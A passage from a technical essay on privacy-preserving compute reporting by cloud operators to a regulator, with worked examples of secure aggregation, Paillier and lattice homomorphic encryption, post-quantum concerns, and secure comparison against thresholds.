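*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) examines how little randomness and communication such protocols need when up to *T* of *N* participants may collude with the server. Its scheme uses *N*(*T* + 1) random numbers for each number in the total and exchanges *N*(*N* − 1) numbers to set up the masks. Both amounts are either optimal or within a factor of two of optimal. For ten operators, three of whom might collude with the regulator, this means 40 random numbers, 90 numbers exchanged beforehand, ten masked figures, and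 one or two more numbers' worth of messages to remove the masks if everyone stays online. At eight bytes each, all the messages together come to less than a kilobyte, so the randomness and communication required are no obstacle to adding up compute figures in this way, even with protection against dropouts and collusion.

The limit on absences is more important. In Zhu and colleagues' setting, at most *N* − *T* − 1 participants can be missing when the server removes the masks, so those who remain must outnumber the possible colluders. Otherwise the colluders could complete the calculation themselves, for any selection of figures they liked. With four operators and protection against two colluders, only one may be absent. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Dropout and Collusion*, proved that the same condition holds when participants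 send their messages through relays, as they might if a national agency forwarded their figures to a foreign regulator.

### A missing operator changes the answer

When a model is trained on phones, a few missing participants hardly matter, because the server uses a random subset of phones anyway and the average over 990 is about as useful as the average over 1,000. In the running example, however, D's absence changes the total from 108 to 93 and the answer from "above" to "below". A protocol that recovers smoothly from D's dropout would add the remaining figures correctly but give the regulator the wrong answer.

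Usage is never negative, so if A, B and C alone had exceeded 100 units, D's figure could not have changed the answer. A partial total below 100 units is inconclusive until every operator has reported.

The regulator also cannot safely publish 93 now and a corrected total of 108 later, because subtracting one from the other would reveal D's figure. For the same reason, the internet protocol for private statistics described below allows the servers to release a result for each batch of reports only once.

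It would therefore be better for operators to use a version without dropout recovery. If an operator is missing, the regulator gets no result, finds out why, and repeats the count with new masks. This version is also simpler, because Zhu and colleagues show that any protocol able to tolerate dropouts needs an extra round to remove the masks even when nobody drops out, while one that requires everybody to take part can finish after a single masked message from each participant. The drawback is that any operator can block the count by not taking part, so the duty to participate would need to carry penalties. Recovery is more useful for the computing parties, whose failure delays the answer but doesn't change what the figures mean.

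### Who runs the calculation

*SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods for training models on private data, distinguishes between those who supply data (input parties), those who compute on it (computing parties) and those who receive the result (output parties). Here, the operators are always input parties and the regulator is the output party. The operators can also act as the computing parties or leave that role to outsiders.

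Four operators can add up their figures themselves with additive sharing. Each splits its figure into four pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the other three. Alternatively, they can all send pieces to two or three outside servers, which the ICO calls the delegated model. The table compares the two layouts, assuming two outside servers and a regulator that publishes the total.

| | Operators compute | Two outside servers compute |
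|---|---|---|
| Messages | 12 pieces between operators, then 4 partial sums | 8 pieces to the servers, then 2 partial sums |
| Who must stay online | Every operator until the end | Both servers; operators can leave after sending |
| Who could learn A's figure | B, C and D together | The two servers together, or B, C and D together |

An operator that computes for itself always holds one piece of its own figure, so nobody can reconstruct the figure from pieces without its help. Output leakage is still possible. If B, C and D combine their figures to get 66 units and learn that the total is 108, they know that A supplied 42.

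Operators could do without a central server by broadcasting masked figures to one another. Zhang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation over Regular Graphs*, found that when each participant has *d* neighbors, the group needs at least *d* independent random numbers in total for every number they add. Four operators all connected to one another would need at least three, half as many as the six pairwise masks above. But each operator would learn the sum of its neighbors' figures, so A would find out that its rivals had supplied 66 units in total.

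Outside servers seem the better choice for a regular count by about ten operators, who have little to install and do not all need to be online at once. Comparing a hidden total with the compute threshold also takes more messages than adding, and two or three servers can exchange these more easily than ten companies can. However, the operators must trust the servers not to collude. The ICO also describes a hybrid in which an organization runs one server and an outside provider runs the other. For this count, the operators might jointly run one server and the regulator the other.

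The server-run layout is close to becoming an internet standard. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (DAP), which they are developing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The October 2026 version is still a draft. The responsible working group has reached consensus on it, but it still needs expert review and another revision.

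DAP has exactly two servers, a "leader" and a "helper". Each participant splits its number into two pieces, encrypts one for each server and sends both to the leader, which forwards the helper's piece without being able to read it. The servers check that the hidden number is in the permitted range and add up their pieces. A "collector", here the regulator, combines the two partial sums. The figures stay private if at least one server is honest, but the total is correct only if both are. Because the collector sees the total, the protocol would need an additional step before the servers release their sums if the regulator were entitled only to a yes or no.

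DAP also assumes many participants, which Geoghegan and colleagues say is necessary for reasonable privacy. The servers do not release a result for fewer reports than an agreed minimum. Four or even ten operators are far fewer than the designers had in mind.

DAP is built on a cryptographic scheme with its own specification, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, which is in its final round of approval at the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's research counterpart. In August 2026 Stanislav Smyshlyaev, who was guiding the document through review, pointed out that if the servers are also the only participants and just one of them is honest, the others can work out its number from the sum. This warning applies directly to operators who compute the sum themselves. Smyshlyaev suggested either withdrawing the general claim that one honest server is enough or stating that the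 analysis does not cover this case.

Geoghegan and colleagues also advise against letting both servers depend on the same supplier. If both stored their unencrypted pieces with one cloud company, that company could reconstruct every participant's number. The risk is greater for compute reporting because the cloud companies are the participants. If both servers ran at operator A, A could read the figures of B, C and D. At least one server should therefore run on hardware that none of the reporting operators controls.

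## Adding encrypted figures when no one holds the whole key

Homomorphic encryption is a third way to add the four operators' figures. Each operator encrypts its figure once and can then go offline. Anyone can add the encrypted figures without decrypting them, but only the holder of a secret key can read the result. The main difficulty is deciding who should have that key.

### Multiplying ciphertexts to add figures

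Pascal Paillier published the best-known scheme for sums in 1999. Its public key is a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a figure *m*, an operator draws a random number *r* and computes the ciphertext

*c* = (1 + *n*)^*m* × *r*^*n*, modulo *n*²

Multiplying two such ciphertexts adds their exponents *m*, so the product is an encryption of the sum. The random numbers keep two encryptions of the same figure from looking alike.

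With the tiny primes 11 and 13, *n* is 143 and *n*² is 20,449. Figures here wrap at 143 instead of 1,024 because *n* must be a product of two different odd primes.

| Operator | Figure | Random number | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 2 | 12,955 |
| B | 31 | 3 | 14,569 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 17,571 |
| D | 15 | 7 | 11,299 |
| Sum of figures; product of the rest | 108 | 210 | 8,548 |

Anyone who knows the primes can calculate the secret key, here the exponent 1,860. Raising a ciphertext to that power turns the random part into 1 and leaves (1 + *n*)^*m* unchanged. For 8,548, the result is 144^108, or (1 + 143)^108. When this is expanded, every term after the second contains 143² and vanishes, leaving 1 + 143 × 108 = 15,445. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 143 gives the total, 108.

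The same key also decrypts a single report. A's 12,955 raised to the power 1,860 becomes 6,007, which is 1 + 143 × 42, so A's figure is 42. A regulator with the whole key could therefore read every operator's figure, and the encryption would protect the operators only from outsiders and from one another.

### Splitting the key

In *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*, Fouque, Poupard and Stern (2000) divided the decryption key for Paillier's encryption scheme among several holders. Damgård and Jurik (2001) developed a more general version that can also encrypt much larger numbers.

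The key holders first need an *n* whose factors none of them knows. A trusted dealer could choose the primes, hand out pieces of the key and destroy the rest, but the operators would have to trust that the dealer kept no copy. Alternatively, the holders can generate *n* jointly with a separate MPC protocol. This is slow because they have to test whether hidden numbers are prime, but they only do it once per key.

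Suppose the regulator holds one piece of the secret key, 6,125, and an auditor appointed by the operators holds the other, 4,315. The pieces add up to 10,440. Exponents wrap around at 8,580 for this *n*, so subtracting 8,580 from the sum gives the secret key, 1,860. *Pura* (2025), a design for private face recognition, splits a Paillier key between two parties in much the same way.

The operators encrypt as before and publish their ciphertexts, which anyone can multiply to get 8,548. The regulator then raises 8,548 to the power 6,125 to get one partial decryption, 12,673, and the auditor raises it to the power 4,315 to get another, 474. The product of the two modulo 20,449 is 15,445, so the total is 108. Neither holder has learned the other's piece of the key.

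If the regulator asked for a partial decryption of 12,955 and the auditor complied, the regulator would learn A's 42. The auditor should therefore multiply all the published ciphertexts itself and help decrypt only that product, refusing any other request, including one for a product that leaves out one operator.

With more than two holders, the key can be split so that not all of them are needed to decrypt. *A Privacy-Preserving Protocol for the Kidney Exchange Problem* (2020) uses a version that requires a chosen minimum number of parties, the decryption quorum, to cooperate. The pieces come from Shamir's secret sharing, but combining them may require division, which the holders cannot do without knowing the number at which exponents wrap around. That number would reveal the primes. In the variant that *Towards Distributed Privacy-Preserving Prediction* (2019) adopts, each of *N* holders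 therefore multiplies its exponent by 2 × *N*! (48 for four holders). This makes every fraction a whole number, and whoever combines the partial decryptions removes the extra factor from the total.

A dishonest key holder can change the total without knowing what it is. If the auditor sent 17,920 instead of 474, the regulator would calculate 98, and the developer would appear to be below the compute threshold. To guard against this, each holder in the Damgård–Jurik version used in *Practically Efficient Secure Computation of Rank-based Statistics Over Distributed Datasets* (2023) attaches a zero-knowledge proof that its partial decryption matches its piece of the key. The proof reveals nothing else about that piece.

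The regulator could also hold a key that decrypts only the sum. Shi and colleagues (2011) designed such a scheme in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*. Every participant has a secret number, and the aggregator's key is the negative of their sum. Each participant masks its encrypted figure using its secret number and a public value that changes each period. When the regulator multiplies all four contributions and applies its key, the masks cancel. If it applies the key to A's contribution alone, the masks of B, C and D don't cancel, and the result is meaningless. The regulator can decrypt the sum without help, but not if any operator's contribution is missing, much as with pairwise masks.

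### Lattice schemes and why decryption needs noise

A second family of schemes, lattice-based encryption, hides figures behind equations that contain small errors. In simplified form, an operator multiplies its figure by 1,000, adds a small random error, and adds a large number that only the secret key can remove. The sum of four such ciphertexts might decrypt to 108,007. Rounding this to the nearest thousand and dividing by 1,000 gives the total, 108. The total is correct as long as the errors add up to less than 500.

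Mouchet and colleagues (2021) described a split-key version in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*. Generating a joint key is much easier than with Paillier because each holder chooses its own secret, and the full key is the sum of these secrets. The process needs no dealer, and nobody assembles the full key. In the basic version, all holders must take part in decryption.

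To decrypt, each holder multiplies its secret by a public part of the ciphertext. Anyone who saw the exact product could usually divide by the public part and obtain the secret, so the holder adds fresh random noise before publishing the result. The noise also has to be much larger than the error already in the ciphertext, here 7, because that error depends on the secret keys and the random choices made in encryption. If two holders add 212 and −148, the combined result is 108,071, which still rounds to 108, and the 7 is hard to recover. Partial decryptions in Paillier's scheme don't need this noise, because finding the exponent from the result is a hard problem.

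Some lattice schemes, developed for tasks such as machine learning that tolerate small inaccuracies, return approximate results like 108.007 without rounding them. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that releasing these results can expose the secret key. The error in each result provides equations in the key, which someone with enough results and their ciphertexts can solve. Li and Micciancio recovered keys from several widely used software libraries this way. Developers can prevent the attack by adding noise to a result before releasing it, but this makes the result even less accurate. An exact scheme removes the error by rounding, if its designers have left enough room for the error. It also suits a legal count better, because random noise shouldn't decide whether a total very close to 100 falls above or below it.

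### Encryption or secret sharing?

Suppose four operators report usage and three outside parties help compute the total. With secret sharing, the operators send twelve pieces and the parties return three partial sums. With a split key, the operators publish four ciphertexts and up to three key holders return partial decryptions. Operators don't need to contact the key holders, and adding another key holder doesn't give them more work, but decryption requires its own exchange of messages. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026), which applies Paillier encryption to linked industrial plants, describes this extra round and the need to synchronize the key holders as the tradeoff for not trusting a single key holder.

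Capano and colleagues describe homomorphic encryption as requiring a lot of computation and MPC as requiring a lot of communication, but neither matters much for a handful of totals. With a 2,048-bit modulus, a Paillier ciphertext takes up 512 bytes, compared with eight bytes for a typical secret share. One ciphertext has room for about 30 figures of 64 bits each, so an operator could report on 30 developers at once. *SOCI⁺* (2023), a toolkit for computing on encrypted integers, speeds up partial decryption by using a private key of only 448 bits for a modulus of this size, though an ordinary computer takes well under a second for this step even without the shorter key. Lattice ciphertexts are larger. A typical small one contains two lists of 4,096 numbers of 109 bits each and takes up about 110 kilobytes, but it can hold thousands of figures.

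Encryption makes auditing easier than secret sharing does. If the operators sign and publish their ciphertexts, any observer can check that all four were included and multiply them to confirm the product, 8,548. With secret sharing, the pieces must stay private, so outsiders cannot repeat the addition unless the protocol includes further proofs. *Helen* (2019), a system for competing organizations to train a model together, also uses Paillier ciphertexts as binding commitments, since each can be opened to only one figure. Here, that means Operator D could not later claim that its ciphertext, 11,299, had stood for 5 units.

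The effect of losing a key holder depends on the quorum. *Helen* requires every holder to take part, so one lost piece would leave all ciphertexts under that key unreadable. For compute reporting this would mean a delay, because the operators still have their figures and can encrypt them again under a new key. A quorum of three out of five tolerates two losses, but any three holders who collude can read every individual figure encrypted under that key. In additive secret sharing, once a single honest computing party deletes its pieces after a count, the other parties can never reconstruct those figures. Key holders could achieve the same protection by changing keys for each count, which takes little work with the lattice scheme of Mouchet and colleagues but is laborious with Paillier.

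### How long the figures stay secret

Someone can record ciphertexts today and decrypt them when better attacks become available, and if the ciphertexts are public, they don't even need to intercept them. It isn't clear how long compute figures need protection. Rivals may care little about a training run from ten years ago, but a government might still want to know how much compute a defense contractor used. The table lists what each method relies on.

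| Method | Assumption behind the secrecy | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Secret shares | None for the pieces themselves | None |
| Pairwise masks from lists exchanged in advance | None, if the lists are truly random | None |
| Pairwise masks from key agreement | Diffie–Hellman | Breaks it |
| Shi and colleagues' aggregator key | Diffie–Hellman | Breaks it |
| Paillier, with or without a split key | Factoring | Breaks it |
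| Mouchet and colleagues' split key | Structured lattices | No practical attack known; theoretical attack published in November 2026 |

"None" applies only if nobody can read the pieces on their way to the computing parties. An eavesdropper who recorded all three of A's connections and later broke their encryption could add the pieces and get 42. Paillier's scheme rests on the "composite residuosity" assumption, that nobody without the primes can tell the random part of a ciphertext from other numbers. Factoring *n* would break the scheme, but nobody has proved that this is the only way to break it.

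Structured lattices have algebraic regularities, absent from unstructured lattices, that make encryption faster and ciphertexts smaller. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new attack, found with AI, on certain problems involving structured lattices. The attack requires a quantum computer. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes it as quasi-polynomial, meaning that the attacker's work grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers had expected the work to grow much faster.

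The attack is far from practical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, on structured lattices. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of these standards, and older attacks need less computation. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks with ordinary computers, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

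Experts differ on what this means for the longer term. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anthropic said the attack had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of them, according to a Reuters report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written shortly before the paper came out, concluded that these structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers and expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but leaves open whether improvements will make the standards easier to break.

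These assessments do not establish how safe homomorphic encryption is. CIRG explains that the speedup applies as the "degree", the size of each structured component, grows. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and gain security by using more components. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives 256 to 1,024 as the range for standardized lattice schemes and says the attack needs far larger degrees. Homomorphic schemes commonly use degrees of several thousand or more, so estimates of the computation needed to attack the standards do not automatically apply to them. Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award winner and co-founder of a company that sells homomorphic encryption, recommends choosing parameters large enough to withstand better attacks in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*.

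CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under the direction of the cryptographer Nigel Smart, derives an attack of this general kind for keys made up of zeros and ones. The derivation depends on a theorem from other recent preprints, and the paper does not claim that the attack is practical.

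Other discoveries concern cryptography already in wide use. On 2 December, ONCD, NSA and CISA's *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reported that American AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some of it. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the theories then circulating among experts, but these were inferences and second-hand reports. The public statements therefore do not show whether factoring or Diffie–Hellman is affected, and operators choosing a protocol cannot assume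 that either is safe.

Both were due for replacement anyway because of quantum computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's plan for that change, appeared in October. Soghoian says NIST now intends to set earlier deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

For a count by about ten operators, secret sharing is the more cautious choice, with each connection protected by both post-quantum encryption and a scheme built on different mathematics. CIRG encourages such hybrids in general, along with designs in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. Replacing a scheme protects only future reports, because anyone who could break the old one could still read the ciphertexts that operators had already published. If public auditing is important enough to justify publishing ciphertexts,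 encryption based on unstructured lattices would avoid the structure that Anthropic's attack exploits. Its keys and ciphertexts are larger, which is a serious drawback for web traffic but would matter little for ten companies that report once a month.

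## Revealing only whether the total crosses the threshold

Operators can add their figures using secret shares, masks or encryption, but in every example so far someone learns the total, 108. If the regulator is entitled only to a yes or no, the computing parties have to keep the total in shares and run a secure comparison, a protocol that reveals only which of two numbers is larger.

### Why comparing is harder than adding

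In the secret-sharing example, the three computing parties held partial sums of 825, 702 and 629. Party 1 can subtract the threshold of 100 from its own share without sending a message to the others, which leaves it with 725. The three shares now add up to 2,056, which wraps to 8, the difference between the total and the threshold.

The parties then treat the hidden result as a signed number. Values from 0 to 511 stand for themselves, and those from 512 to 1,023 stand for negative numbers. The top bit, the binary digit worth 512, is therefore 0 if the total is at or above the threshold and 1 if it is below. A total of 108 gives 8, whose top bit is 0. A total of 93 gives −7, stored as 1,017, whose top bit is 1.

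The parties cannot find this bit from the top bits of their shares alone. The shares 725, 702 and 629 are 512 + 213, 512 + 190 and 512 + 117. Three times 512 wraps to 512, so the top bit would be 1 if the remainders did not carry. But the remainders add up to 520, which carries another 512, and four times 512 wraps to 0, so the top bit is 0. Whether there is a carry depends on the lower bits of all three shares, which the parties must not show one another.

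The trick also needs enough bits to keep the top bit at 0 when the total is above the threshold. In this example, a total of 700 would give 600, whose top bit is 1, and the answer would wrongly be "below". With 64-bit arithmetic this is not a problem.

### One comparison, step by step

The usual solution is to add a random mask to the hidden number, open the result, and correct for the mask afterward. *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for arithmetic that wraps at a power of two, as the arithmetic here does.

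The mask is a random number between 0 and 1,023 that no party knows. The parties hold shares of the whole number and separate shares of each of its ten bits. Suppose the mask is 700. The parties add their shares of 700 to their shares of 8 and open the sum, 708. Every mask was equally likely, so 708 reveals nothing about the 8. Each comparison needs a new mask.

The hidden number is the opened value minus the mask. As in subtraction on paper, its top bit depends on the top bits of both numbers and on the borrow from the lower bits (1 if there is a borrow, 0 if not). The hidden number's top bit is 1 if an odd number of these three values are 1. The table shows a total of 108 with two different masks, then a total of 93.

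| | Total 108, mask 700 | Total 108, mask 507 | Total 93, mask 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden difference from 100 | 8 | 8 | 1,017 (−7) |
| Opened value | 708 | 515 | 693 |
| Top bit of opened value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top bit of mask | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lower nine bits of opened value | 196 | 3 | 181 |
| Lower nine bits of mask | 188 | 507 | 188 |
| Borrow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top bit of the difference | 0 | 0 | 1 |
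| Answer | at or above | at or above | below |

The parties learn only the opened value and the answer. To find the borrow, they must compare a public number, 196 (011000100 in binary), with a hidden one, 188 (010111100), whose bits they hold in shares. The steps below show the digits openly, but the parties work on shares of them.

1. They mark every position where the two numbers differ, which gives 001111000. Because one number is public, each mark is just the hidden bit, flipped if the public bit is 1.
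2. Going from left to right, they turn every digit after the first 1 into a 1, which gives 001111111.
3. They compare each digit with its left neighbor and keep only the place where the 1s begin, 001000000. This is the first difference.
4. They add up the digits at those positions where the public number has a 0. The sum is 1 if the mask is larger and 0 otherwise. Here the public number has a 1 at the first difference, so the sum is 0 and there is no borrow.

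*ORQ* (2025), a system for analyzing private data, uses a similar method to find the first digit that differs when both numbers are hidden. In its example, 7 (0111) and 5 (0101) first differ in the third digit, where 7 has the 1.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 need no messages, but step 2 requires the parties to multiply hidden bits. To multiply *x* and *y*, they use a prepared set of secret-shared random bits *a*, *b* and *c*, where *c* = *a* × *b*. They reveal *d* = *x* + *a* and *e* = *y* + *b* (modulo 2) to each other, which keeps *x* and *y* hidden because *a* and *b* are random. Each party then calculates its share of *xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de* alone. Every multiplication uses up one prepared set and requires an exchange of messages.

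The parties can perform many multiplications at once, but some depend on the results of others, so they need several rounds. In each round, every party waits for the others' messages. *More efficient comparison protocols for MPC* (Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega) describes a common method that takes 120 multiplications in six rounds for 64-bit numbers. The paper's own version processes two or more bits at a time and sends less than half as much data after the preparation.

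### The main families of protocols

Andrew Yao posed the problem in 1982 as two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. His solution, garbled circuits, suits two servers. One server writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates, replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels, and encrypts each gate so that a pair of input labels unlocks only the correct output label. The other server obtains the labels for its own input without revealing that input, then evaluates the circuit, seeing only labels. For compute reporting, the circuit would add the two servers' shares and output the top bit.

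Garbled circuits need only two rounds but send a lot of data, because the label that stands for a single bit is typically 128 bits long. They also need extra protection against a malicious server that builds an incorrect circuit. One remedy is for that server to build at least 40 circuits and let the other server open and check a random selection.

In *Unconditionally Secure Constant-Rounds Multi-party Computation for Equality, Comparison, Bits and Exponentiation*, Damgård, Fitzi and colleagues (2006) converted secret shares of a hidden number into shares of its bits. According to Wang and colleagues, a comparison took 44 rounds, regardless of the length of the numbers. Researchers soon replaced the full conversion with masked opening, as in the example above.

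Comparison also works under homomorphic encryption. Suppose the regulator and the operators' auditor each hold a piece of the key, as in the Paillier example. The auditor adds a large random mask to the encrypted total, and they decrypt the result together. The regulator then knows the total plus the mask, while the auditor knows the threshold of 100 plus the mask. The total is over the threshold if the regulator's number is larger, and comparing the two numbers privately is the millionaires' problem again.

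The regulator could now encrypt its number bit by bit under a separate key. The auditor would combine these ciphertexts with its own bits so that one of the results is an encrypted zero only if the auditor's number is larger. It would multiply each result by a random factor and shuffle them before returning them, so the regulator could check for a zero but learn nothing else. *Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison* (Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard, 2008) reports that comparing 16-bit numbers took 0.28 seconds with 1,024-bit keys. *A correction to "Efficient and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions"* (2008), by the same three cryptographers, reports that the encryption scheme in their original paper on this design needed a small change to be secure.

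More recent work on secret shares focuses on producing the mask, because the parties need it both as a number and as bits. Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*, call such a mask an edaBit. Each party chooses a random number and shares it in both forms, and the parties add these numbers to get a mask that nobody knows. If some parties may be malicious, the parties open a random sample and check the rest against one another, since a party might have shared bits that did not match its number. Earlier methods produced each bit of the mask separately, which required far more communication. Rabbit, published by Makri and colleagues in 2021, builds on edaBits and also works when the numbers use the full range of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues treat it as the benchmark to improve on.

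Function secret sharing needs the least communication during the comparison itself. A dealer chooses the mask and gives two servers one key each. The servers open the masked number, and each applies its key to that number to calculate a share of the answer. This takes one round of communication but relies on the dealer to supply the keys. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests a way for the two servers to create the keys without a dealer. Preparing 100 comparisons took 1.3 seconds for 8-bit numbers and 4.6 seconds for 16-bit numbers, and the work grows exponentially with the bit length. The paper has no results for 32 or 64 bits because the preparation practically never finished.

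| Method | Rounds | Data for one 64-bit comparison | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled circuits | 2 | About 2 kilobytes, after setup | Two servers |
| Full bit decomposition (2006) | 44 | Not given | A majority of honest parties |
| Masked opening with edaBits | Grows slowly with the length of the numbers | 50 bytes to 160 kilobytes, including preparation | Depends on the version |
| Function secret sharing | 1 | 16 bytes, after setup | A trusted dealer, in practice |

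### What a quarterly count would cost

Escudero and colleagues measured edaBits in MP-SPDZ, a widely used open-source MPC framework. They ran a million comparisons of 63-bit numbers in parallel on Amazon servers, and their figures include the preparation. The last column shows an older method that does not switch to binary arithmetic.

| Parties and protection | Comparisons per second | Data per comparison | Older method, comparisons per second |
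|---|---|---|---|
| Three parties, one may be semi-honest | 1,607,600 | 0.4 kilobits | 500,600 |
| Three parties, one may be malicious | 170,400 | 5.4 kilobits | 76,400 |
| Two parties, one may be semi-honest | 275,600 | 39 kilobits | 5,200 |
| Two parties, one may be malicious | 4,400 | 1,310 kilobits | 500 |

Suppose a regulator checks 300 developers every quarter, with one comparison each. Even in the most demanding setting, where one of two servers may be malicious, each quarter's checks require about 49 megabytes of data. Small batches are less efficient per comparison than a batch of a million, and servers in different countries wait longer for each other's messages. But for a few hundred comparisons, the waiting should add only seconds, because all the comparisons can share the same rounds of communication.

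Wang and colleagues simulated a slow connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds. With protection against malicious parties, 10,000 comparisons of 64-bit numbers took 48.8 seconds using Rabbit and 26.2 seconds using one of their protocols. Another of their protocols was 16 to 19 times as fast as Rabbit for ten comparisons of slightly shorter numbers.

These gains come from a dealer that prepares the random numbers and takes no further part. The dealer sees none of the figures but knows the masks. If it learned from one computing party that the opened value was 708, it could subtract the mask of 700 and find that the total was 108. Wang and colleagues assume that the dealer does not collude with anyone. A quarterly count does not need this assumption, since the computing parties can prepare their own masks in advance.

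Much of the recent progress has been for applications such as machine learning, where a user is waiting for the result. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a new two-server protocol took 0.7 milliseconds for 100 comparisons of 64-bit numbers on a fast local network, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for garbled circuits. But with preparation included, the new protocol took 339 milliseconds, while garbled circuits still took 2.4. These timings are for semi-honest servers. For a count every three months, total time is the better measure, and both totals are negligible.

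The regulator can therefore choose a protocol for its security and for the quality of the available software. *SoK: Demystifying the multiverse of MPC protocols* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025) compares 25 protocols in MP-SPDZ and recommends using the smallest group of computing parties that provides the necessary trust. Among protocols that withstand malicious parties, the two fastest for comparisons with an honest majority give each of three parties several overlapping shares. Without an honest majority, the fastest for comparisons was Tinier, which works directly on bits.

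### Who receives the answer

At the end, each computing party holds a share of the top bit. If they send these shares only to the regulator, no computing party learns the answer. They could also send them to the developer, which already knows its own total and may want to contest the result, as the EU's AI Act allows. They have less reason to tell the operators. B supplied 31 units, so it could infer from the answer "above" that its rivals had supplied at least 69.

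The choice of computing parties also affects whether the result arrives at all. De Viti and colleagues distinguish fairness, where either all parties learn the result or none do, from guaranteed output delivery, where everyone entitled to the result receives it. Fairness matters little if the regulator is the only recipient, but guaranteed delivery is very important because a computing party might stop the run to protect a developer.

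A protocol can guarantee an answer only if a majority of the computing parties are honest. With three servers, two honest ones can finish without the third if the protocol includes this guarantee, but many faster protocols leave it out. With two servers, either can always block the answer. Some protocols at least identify a party that caused the failure, which would let a regulator penalize it.

### Several bands and hidden thresholds

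The parties can check the same hidden total against thresholds from more than one law. For the European threshold of 10 units and the Californian threshold of 100, they subtract each from the total and run both comparisons at the same time. The differences are 98 and 8, so both answers are "at or above". Each additional threshold gives the parties more data to exchange but doesn't add waiting time.

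An intermediate band would be useful because the figures are estimates, and a small error in the assumed utilization can change the answer. With cuts at 90 and 110, the answer could be "clearly below", "too close to tell" or "clearly above", and the regulator would request records in the middle case. The disadvantage is that the regulator would then know the total to within 20 units. The computing parties could test for a band by combining two ordinary comparisons or by using a dedicated interval protocol, such as the one by Yu, Lu and colleagues in *SIM*.

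The threshold can also stay hidden. The regulator enters −100, which is 924 in this arithmetic, and splits it into shares just as operators split their figures. The parties add it to the total, giving 108 + 924 = 1,032, which wraps to 8. They then continue as before without learning that the threshold is 100. This adds almost no work as long as the numbers leave part of the range unused. Malten and colleagues note that protocols for the full range need three bitwise comparisons instead of one or two.

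Legal thresholds are public, but a regulator may use a lower cut-off to select developers for inspection and keep it secret so that they don't stay just below it. Secrecy makes it harder to see whether the regulator is using the system properly. The regulator could work out the total by trying different cut-offs on the same figures. The operators could require it to commit to one cut-off in advance, in a form that an auditor can check later.

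### Opening individual figures only above the threshold

If the answer is "above", the regulator knows that a developer needs attention but not which operators to ask for invoices. The protocol can therefore automatically release the individual figures to the regulator if the total is at or above the threshold, and release none of them otherwise.

The parties convert the hidden top bit into a hidden release bit, which is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. They multiply each operator's figure by this bit while both are still in shares, then reveal only the products to the regulator. For a total of 108, the products are 42, 31, 20 and 15. If D had supplied 5 units instead of 15, the total would be 98 and all four products would be 0. Wang and colleagues call this operation "Select" and list it among the standard uses of a comparison protocol.

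The parties hold the top bit in shares modulo 2 but the figures in shares modulo 1,024, so they need to convert the bit. To do this, they use a random bit that they already hold in both forms, and reveal only whether it equals the top bit. If it does, they use their modulo-1,024 shares of the random bit in place of the top bit, and if not, they use shares of the random bit's opposite. They can then do all four multiplications in a single round.

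The same method can release more than one number per operator. Each operator could encrypt its job records with a random key, give the ciphertext to the regulator and enter the key into the protocol. The parties would multiply the key by the release bit, so the regulator would obtain either the key or 0. A more limited version would release only the names of operators with nonzero figures, so the regulator would know whom to ask for records. This would reveal less about the operators' business, but the regulator would have to wait for their replies.

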